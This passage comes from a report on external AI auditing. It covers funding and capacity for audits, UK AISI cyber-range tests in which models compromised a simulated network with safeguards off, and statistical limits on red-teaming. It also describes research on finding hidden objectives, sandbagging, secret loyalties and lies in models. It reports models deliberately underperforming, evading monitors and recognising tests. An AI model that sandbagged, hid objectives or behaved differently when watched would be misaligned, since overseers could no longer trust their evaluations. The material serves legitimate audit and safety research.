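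These rules would help, but the developer would still be paying. Alternative sources of money include insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, Brundage and colleagues find too little evidence to recommend any of these options, and ask for research and for progress by the end of 2026. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was still proposing a new body to fund and accredit evaluators. The lack of a settled funding source is a serious gap in the plan, since AAL-3 requires the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

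### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR has 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Kahn points out that AI developers can often hire these people away with lucrative offers.

Brundage proposes "dream teams" of professional auditors, penetration testers, safety researchers and academics, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole job. The paper also calls for an accreditation scheme, training for university researchers and legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Without that protection, a small audit firm might avoid the riskiest models for fear that a developer would sue it.

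Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels, though not at the highest. That is plausible for computer security, where penetration testing is well established, but less so for questions such as whether a model is sandbagging, which very few people have experience investigating.

Demand for audits may grow faster than the supply of auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. If laws require more audits than competent people can do, some firms will rush them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want regularly published figures on how many audits the field can handle and how good those audits are.

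### Audits as a formality

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors design their own tests and keep them private, and would forbid developers to train on the questions, to stop developers from tuning their models to familiar tests. Auditors could also register their methods and pass marks before seeing any results, which would make it harder to lower the pass marks later.

Someone would have to check the auditors too. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. An AI equivalent could ask a second team to repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work. In *Schellman CEO*, a critique of a White House deal on AI, Desai (2026) also asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest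 in the answer.

Oversight would reduce the problem but not remove it. Brundage and colleagues concede that financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and too much focus on procedure since the post-Enron reforms.

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system might overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. That last failure could easily happen in court. Brundage and colleagues list legal evidence among an audit's benefits for developers, since a company could use a good report to show it had taken reasonable care. They rightly oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits, which would leave the people harmed worse off than if no audit had taken place.

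### Standards still to be written

The assurance levels specify how thoroughly an auditor should investigate, but not what counts as safe enough. Existing laws generally require developers to have a safety policy but let them decide much of its content. Many companies' policies are vague about how well their safeguards work, so an auditor has little to verify.

The first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, AEF-1, covers topics including the evaluator's independence, access and freedom to publish. AVERI staff helped write it, but Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have.

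Brundage and colleagues want the goals of an audit to stay stable while the methods change with the technology. They would base the standards on laws, industry practice and the companies' own commitments. They also mention a proposal for governments to set the acceptable level of risk and private bodies to work out how to meet it, but do not endorse a particular approach.

Auditing companies against their own commitments is a reasonable way to begin, because auditors can start at once and a broken promise is easy to explain to the public. But it rewards companies that promise little. An auditor can count the accounts able to copy Larch's weights, but somebody else has to decide whether protection against ten hackers with $1 million is enough.

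## Red-teaming by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models before and after their release. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest simulated company network it had built, with no human help. This test measured what the models can do with their safeguards off. Red-teamers attack the safeguards to find out whether outsiders could use those abilities in the public product. In both kinds of test, testers can prove a danger exists much more easily than they can rule one out.

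### The Zero Energy tests

AISI runs these tests on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when something goes wrong. One range, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and had experts review the design, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

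AISI planted a weak route in an earlier range for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the new range has no such route, so the models had to find their own way through.

Several conditions affect how to read the results:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding.
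- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold.
- The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run.

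The median cost of a successful run fell by about 60 per cent, from about $429 for GPT-6 Astra to about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released less than eleven weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI did not time any human attackers. The five months that some press coverage compared with this run was the time AISI's staff had spent building the range, not breaking into it.

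AISI's earlier results give some idea of the pace of change. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A "checkpoint" is a saved version of a model.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
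| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Before April, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. The Decoder reported that the next best model at that point, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 of the 32 steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

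AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much, so the table is a poor guide to the exact rate of progress. But private testers have seen a similar jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### When AISI tested, and what changed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November. Thesis9 cites OpenAI's statement to *The Guardian* that the institute had a pre-deployment version. The public learned the result two weeks after the launch.

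AISI tested one model before its release and probably tested the other two afterwards. It built its harder ranges after its April report, and Zero Energy took five months to build, so that range was very unlikely to be ready before September. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI said that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. AISI's findings may have influenced these measures, but OpenAI might have introduced them anyway. It had already strengthened its protections in September, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its preparedness framework.

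AISI also said its results supported the Critical rating. According to OpenAI, a model reaches that tier if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, when given only a general goal. AISI's evidence concerns the second ability. The setup error weakens that evidence a little because the models did not have to get into the network from outside. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start one set of tests outside the network and another with a foothold inside it.

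Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. That advice is useful even if OpenAI's safeguards work perfectly, because other developers may soon have models with similar abilities and weaker filters.

Another outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra had a more traceable effect. SecureBio, an evaluator that specialises in biological risks, received the model on 26 October. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks the model for help in evading the safety checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant, with the separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them.

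SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Variants with all the public safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup layer. It was still worth fixing, because attackers sometimes get past filters and OpenAI disables some filters for trusted customers.

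### Why failures are weaker evidence

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, so GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise this network under these conditions. Its 12 successes in a row are also evidence of reliability. If its true success rate on the range had been below about 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving them.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems and never reached the industrial controls, so AISI did not conclude that it was unable to attack them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that the newer checkpoint solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

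Bad luck could explain some failures. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time. The token budget also matters. AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

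Testers may also know one kind of model better than another. According to The Decoder, AISI has said its results may slightly understate what open-weight models can do because it did not tune its tests for them.

A model might also fail evaluations on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes experiments in which the company pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. It was following instructions, so the experiments are not evidence that it underperforms without being told to, but they show that testers might not notice if it did.

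For these reasons AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

### What a clean result proves

To show that its safeguards work, a developer needs a long series of attacks that all fail. After 300 failed attacks on Larch, the invented coding assistant, the true success rate of attacks could still be nearly 1 in 100.

The same reasoning works for any number of attempts, *n*, provided that they are independent and resemble real attacks. If the safeguards hold every time, the 95 per cent upper bound on their failure rate, *p*, is the rate at which a clean series would have only a 5 per cent chance:

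*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies the formula to a model with a million uses a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

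A human team would need weeks to carry out 3,000 attacks, and even if none succeeded, the result would be compatible with 1,000 failures a day. It would not show that 1,000 failures are likely. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 attacks are too few to distinguish zero from 1,000.

The calculation also treats all of the million uses as attacks like the testers'. If only 100 were, the same bound would allow about one failure every ten days. Either figure might be tolerable for help with homework, but one failure every ten days could be far too many for help with a catastrophic attack.

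### When the bound no longer holds

The formula's assumptions fit light bulbs better than AI models. A factory that tests 3,000 bulbs from a batch can infer a lot about the rest, because the bulbs do not change and nobody is trying to find the bad ones.

Attackers search for phrasings that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose that only one phrasing in 100,000 gets past Larch's. Red-teamers who try 3,000 phrasings at random will miss it 97 per cent of the time. If an attacker then finds it and posts it on a forum, the safeguards' failure rate against attacks could rise, without any change to Larch, to nearly 100 per cent in a day.

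Attackers can also retry failed jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals). In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about three times in five. OpenAI's tests measured only the model's own refusals, so filters and account monitoring might still stop the attacker.

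The testers' attempts are often less independent than they look. If 3,000 prompts are small variations on 50 ideas, the evidence may be closer to that from 50 trials, for which the upper bound is about 6 per cent.

A second problem is that real use may differ from the test. Larch's red-teamers might hold short conversations in English, while a customer leaves the model running overnight in Portuguese with access to the company's email. Three thousand test conversations without a failure put no upper limit on how often the model fails in the customer's use. Zero Energy has a similar limitation. There were no defenders on the network, so AISI could not learn whether the models would avoid detection or do lasting damage in a real company.

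Developers also keep changing their models, which can alter both what the models refuse and what they can do. In SecureBio's test, the perfect refusal record of earlier models did not carry over to the new one. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as many times as the earlier version on The Last Ones. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but the same checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

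The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Summarising OpenAI's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company observed more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That may be too strong, because models also guess wrongly. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that an agent reasoned during an AISI test about whether its surroundings were real. It decided that the code-sharing website GitHub probably was, but apparently concluded that the real developers it had targeted there were part of the exercise.

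Even if a model recognises only some of the trials as tests, the testers' upper bound on its failure rate can be much too low. Suppose that Larch passes 3,000 trials but recognises 2,900 of them as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 100 show how it behaves with ordinary users, and 100 clean trials give an upper bound of about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day. The testers can't correct the bound because they don't know which trials Larch recognised. More trials of the same kind would not help much. The testers could make the tests more realistic or inspect the model's internals, as researchers have tried in later experiments.

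Whether the model recognized that it was being tested matters less for Zero Energy's main result. Although a model that knew might have hidden its skill, it could not have demonstrated a skill it didn't have.

### What a strong safety claim would need

Red-teaming can still support a safety claim if the testers and the developer settle certain things in advance. For Larch, they would need:

- A stated threat. "Larch is safe from misuse" is too vague to test. "Criminals with ordinary technical skills cannot get working help with a break-in more than once in 1,000 attempts" is specific enough, and someone can argue about whether once in 1,000 is acceptable.
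- Testers with enough skill, time and money to stand in for those criminals. Two weeks of work by six generalists is little evidence about what a specialist could do in a year.
- Coverage of the languages, tools, customer settings and kinds of attack that matter, with a list of whatever the testers left out.
- A stopping rule, fixed before the testing starts.
- Retesting whenever the developer changes the model, its instructions, its filters or its tools.
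- Authority to delay the release if the testers find something serious or run out of time.

Stopping rules deserve more attention than they get. Suppose Larch's safeguards fail in 1 per cent of attempts. A batch of 300 trials will still show no failures about 5 per cent of the time. If the company makes a useless adjustment after each batch that contains a failure and then orders another, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting a failure-free batch within 20 attempts. A report that mentioned only the last batch would be badly misleading, so testers should report every batch they run.

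SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra met several of these conditions. It chose its own methods, tested several configurations and checked the updated variant. But it first got access only 22 days before launch, and its final report came four days before launch. If that report had contained a serious new finding, OpenAI would have had little time to fix the problem and test again. Testers could avoid some of this pressure by starting earlier in development, as outside evaluators did in the 2026 pilot at OpenAI.

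Neither SecureBio nor AISI describes having any power to stop the release. To its credit, OpenAI did respond to SecureBio, but a developer facing a close competitor might decide differently. Of all the conditions, the power to stop a release is the one testers are least able to supply for themselves.

### How independent government testers are

As a public body, AISI does not have to please a developer to get its next contract, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest in private auditing. But it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as its research page *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states. Ministers may want AI companies to invest in Britain, and may not welcome a report that embarrasses one of them. AISI also needs developers to provide unreleased models with the safeguards off. If a company can refuse, the testers have a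 reason to stay on good terms with it.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department that assesses new AI systems. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 8 November 2026).

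In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

Critics told the AP that findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also lacks a permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

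None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. An informal reporting line makes it even harder, since it leaves no clear record of who asked for what. AISI also answers to politicians, but it published its test conditions, its number of runs and its own setup error, so other experts can dispute its conclusions.

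Publishing results is probably the most practical protection for a government tester, more so than its position within government. The US road-safety agency is also part of the government, and it crash-tests cars and publishes the data. A duty to publish by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed, would make political interference easier to spot. Even CAISI's earlier habit of publishing did some good, because members of Congress noticed when the reports stopped and began asking why in August.

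## Experiments on how much an auditor must see

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models mostly relied on black-box access, as far as the public knew. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors needed to see much more. Researchers have since tested this argument by planting faults in models and measuring which auditors find them. The results support deeper access for some questions, but for others an auditor would gain more from extra queries.

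### The case against black-box audits

A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argued that testers therefore tend to miss failures with rare triggers.

White-box access lets auditors use several methods that are impossible with queries alone. With the weights, they can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can retrain a copy on a few examples to see whether it still has a forbidden ability. They can also study the activations. This helps them check whether a model tailors its answers to each user's politics, which a black-box auditor can only do by comparing answers. A white-box auditor can try to predict the user's politics from the activations, and if no method succeeds, the model is probably not using that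 information.

Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, documents, training data and internal test results that surround a model.

Cen and Alur (2024) argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. They also argued that it has advantages, because it works for any kind of model, auditors can easily repeat their queries, and the outputs they see are the ones users would get, whereas activations are only a clue to how a model will behave. They left open the question of when an auditor needs more access.

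### Games with planted faults

In an "auditing game", the organisers plant a fault in a model and auditors try to identify it. Marks and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, so that its hidden objective was to earn high scores from reward models. They also trained it to conceal this objective when questioned.

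Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. They found evidence in the model's activations, in its responses to prompts that led it to reveal the objective, and in the training documents. The team that failed had only black-box access through an API (the interface by which other programs use a model).

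The result suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it, and the teams audited only one model. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show which mattered more.

Human teams cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

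The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58 per cent. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many passages of text, the target continued them outside the chat format, and the agent studied the continuations.

White-box tools helped less. On one group of easier models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than about two percentage points. One white-box tool, which altered the activations to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent time following false leads.

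These results don't refute Casper and colleagues. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use the good evidence it had. A skilled person might get more from the same tools. The best black-box tools also needed control over how the target received its text, which an ordinary chat window does not offer.

Another experiment suggests that black-box methods are likely to fail when models sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot such models, and black-box checks failed. Probes of the models' activations were more promising but raised false alarms, and permission to retrain the models helped most. Even with retraining, the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

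*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box auditors did best on models whose written-out reasoning mentioned their bias. The correlation between how often a model's reasoning mentioned the bias and how often auditors identified it was 0.79. If this holds more widely, black-box audits will be weakest against the models auditors should worry about most, those whose written-out reasoning leaves out their biases.

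More material does not always help an auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an automated auditor given a codebase sometimes drew out less of the behaviour it was looking for than it did without one. Transcripts of the target model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit.

Queries can be enough for an auditor when a model does one narrow job. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies, a factor that should raise a patient's risk lowered it. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When the researchers also gave it the weights of two of the unflawed models, its descriptions of those models barely improved.

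The flaws were large, though, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60 per cent of those failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. They therefore suggest that a program check each report against the model before a person reads it. The stroke models also had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, whereas Larch, the invented coding assistant, accepts any text.

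### Trading access against queries and computing power

Arguments about access tend to ignore the other things an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied how far an auditor who is short of access, data (the number of queries) or computing power could make up for it with another of the three.

In outline, their method works as follows:

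1. Choose what the audit should measure, and how to score the auditor's accuracy.
2. Build a "probe", a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever the auditor may see and returns a verdict, and it learns from examples whose correct answers the researchers already know.
3. Choose several amounts of each resource. Access starts with the model's output alone. The next level adds the numerical scores behind the output, and later levels add the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Computing power is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the probe.
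4. Train and test probes at every combination. Goyal and colleagues did this 64 times for each, with different random draws.
5. Connect the combinations that perform equally well, as a contour line on a map connects places of equal height.

If a contour line runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, deep access", the auditor can make up for less access with more queries. Adding more of a resource is useless if it never moves the auditor to a better contour.

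**Fairness.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, such as "approve" and "reject". They used the probe to estimate the gap between the average decisions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

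This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor checks 50 people in each group and the model approves about half of them, the estimated gap will typically be off by about 10 percentage points through chance. With 200 people in each group, the typical error falls to about 5 points. Seeing the hidden layers does little to reduce this error.

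The finding may not extend to every kind of bias. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), a white-box method for language models often found substantial bias where a black-box test showed little.

**Manipulated evidence.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that would be hard to notice. Each substitute resembled the real input, but the classifier gave it the opposite decision with similar confidence.

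They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the decision stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, the numerical score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

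Neither queries nor computing power could replace access here. But the experiment assumes that a developer who swaps the response will hand over the real activations for the substitute input. A more determined developer might forge the activations too, so auditors would do better to run the model themselves.

In the third task, the probe had to decide whether replies from four language models were lies. The models had 24 to 72 billion parameters and were made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In the training examples, a reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe never saw the instruction to deceive. The table gives the average detection scores (AUROC) for the largest probe.

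| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 560 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 |

A probe with 560 transcripts and the word probabilities did about as well as one with 1,800 transcripts and only the text, so an auditor who could not get the probabilities could make up for it with roughly three times as much data. More data did not make up for lacking the hidden layer. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts beat one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Adding deeper layers or making the probe 25 times as large helped little.

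These averages hide differences between models. For Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts with the word probabilities (0.883) did beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.849). If a law set the required level of access based on tests of one model, that level could easily be wrong for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as a model's denial that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data sometimes made the probes perform worse on these lies, probably because they were learning the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Such a probe could badly mislead an auditor who relied on it to find out whether Larch deceives its users.

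### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and even the largest language model was well behind frontier models. The probes also needed many examples with known correct answers, and an auditor of Larch would not have thousands of its replies already sorted into lies and honest mistakes. Goyal and colleagues present their method as a way for researchers to find general patterns before an audit begins.

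The performance figures are lower bounds on what auditors could achieve. A better method might do more with the same resources, so when a probe with little access fails, that does not prove that every auditor with the same access would fail. The published contour maps, however, show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they usually were. The averages in the table above avoid this problem.

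The study did not vary access to training data, internal documents or usage logs, any of which could matter more than access to another hidden layer. Even so, it gives lawmakers good reason not to demand the same access for every audit. They could instead base access on the question each audit has to answer. Measuring a hiring tool's selection rates may take thousands of queries and little else, while checking for falsified evidence requires access to the model's internals. Matching access to the question would be more precise than the assurance levels described earlier, which grant access by general grade.

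### What a developer has to disclose

Suppose Larch's developer says, "Larch, as our customers use it, does not help criminals break into networks." Auditors can't settle this from the weights alone. They also need to know which model the testers used, how the developer trained it, how it runs with its safeguards and what it has done in use.

If the company does not identify the tested model, the claim may describe a product that no customer has. The record should specify the weights, the standing instructions, the filters and the connected tools. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors need access to the same version after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

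Without information about training, a good test result is hard to interpret. Larch's training data may have included the test questions, or the company may have taught it to refuse only the phrasings that earlier testers used. If auditors can read the safety-training examples, they can try phrasings that the examples don't cover. A claim that Larch has no hidden loyalty is especially weak without the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box auditors detected nothing unless they already knew whom the model favoured, while checks of the training data picked out the suspicious examples.

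Auditors who don't know how the safeguards work may credit the model with a refusal that came from a filter. The claim that "Larch itself refuses" would then be false wherever the company switches the filter off, perhaps for its own engineers or a trusted customer. The filters on a public product can also hide what the model can do, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a tester might wrongly conclude that Larch lacks a dangerous ability.

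A claim about real customers needs evidence from real use. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. Usage records could show whether customers use Larch in ways the auditors never tested. Without those records, the company can say only that it knows of no misuse.

The company could give much of this material to auditors in confidence. The published report should still state what the auditors saw and which methods they used. Casper and colleagues concluded that readers cannot properly interpret an audit's result without this information.

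### Checking that the public model is the audited one

Customers learn little from an audit of one model if the company serves them another. The company might switch models to deceive them, or because a compressed copy is cheaper to run. Auditors can check for this in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in how much trust they require.

The check that takes the least effort uses a file hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in Larch's weights would produce a completely different string. The auditor records the hash at the time of the audit and calculates it again from the file on the company's servers. If the weights fill one terabyte and the computer reads two gigabytes a second, the check takes a little over eight minutes. Liu and Yang's published code uses a hash to confirm that other researchers have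 the right stroke data.

A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the company could safely publish it. But an outsider who can only chat with the model has no file to check against it. The company could publish the hash of the audited model and serve a different model, so somebody independent has to inspect the servers. The hash must also cover the instructions, filters and tool settings.

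Outsiders who cannot inspect the servers can try to identify a model by sending questions to the public service and comparing its replies with those of the audited model. *KBF* (2026) proposes a method of this kind and describes the weaknesses of earlier ones. If the questions are always the same, a dishonest provider can recognise them and pass them to the genuine model. Honest providers can also appear dishonest, because the same model may behave differently on different companies' systems. In one study, 10 of 34 pairs of providers running the same model differed more than some pairs of different models did. The check costs only the price of the queries, but a mismatch is a reason to investigate and does not prove fraud.

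A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. It can sign a statement of exactly which program and weights it has loaded, so the auditor has to trust the chip's maker rather than the developer's word. One practical drawback, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that existing enclave systems for this kind of work need all parties to be online at the same time.

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust. At the audit, the developer publishes a "commitment", a code that ties the developer to one set of weights without revealing them, and the auditor confirms that it matches the tested model. When a customer later asks the model a question, the developer can produce a mathematical proof that the committed weights, given that question, lead to the answer the customer received. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

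Producing a zero-knowledge proof of an answer takes far more computing than producing the answer. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would probably have to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone could use them reliably at scale. They did not estimate the cost of either method.

The developer would not need to prove every answer. If, for illustration, a proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the answer, proving one answer in 10,000 would add 10 per cent to the developer's computing. If the developer secretly used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, proofs of 300 randomly chosen answers would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to choose the answers after the developer had given them, because otherwise the developer could use the correct model only when it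 expected a check.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the audited weights produced the answer, not that those weights were safe or that the company had no other copies in use. For now, the most practical approach is probably to record a hash of the weights and inspect the servers unannounced, with outsiders' queries as a cheap extra check.

### Trade secrets, privacy and on-site access

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving evaluators access. A leak of Larch's weights would endanger the public and save a competitor the cost of training its own model. Smaller disclosures can also be harmful. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can work out details such as a model's size from its word probabilities, and that people who test safety filters learn how to bypass them. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's know-how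 to another.

Giving auditors access to training data and usage records also raises privacy concerns, because the people whose information they contain never agreed to let an auditor read it. Training data can contain personal information, and usage records contain customers' conversations, which may include medical details or a client's secrets.

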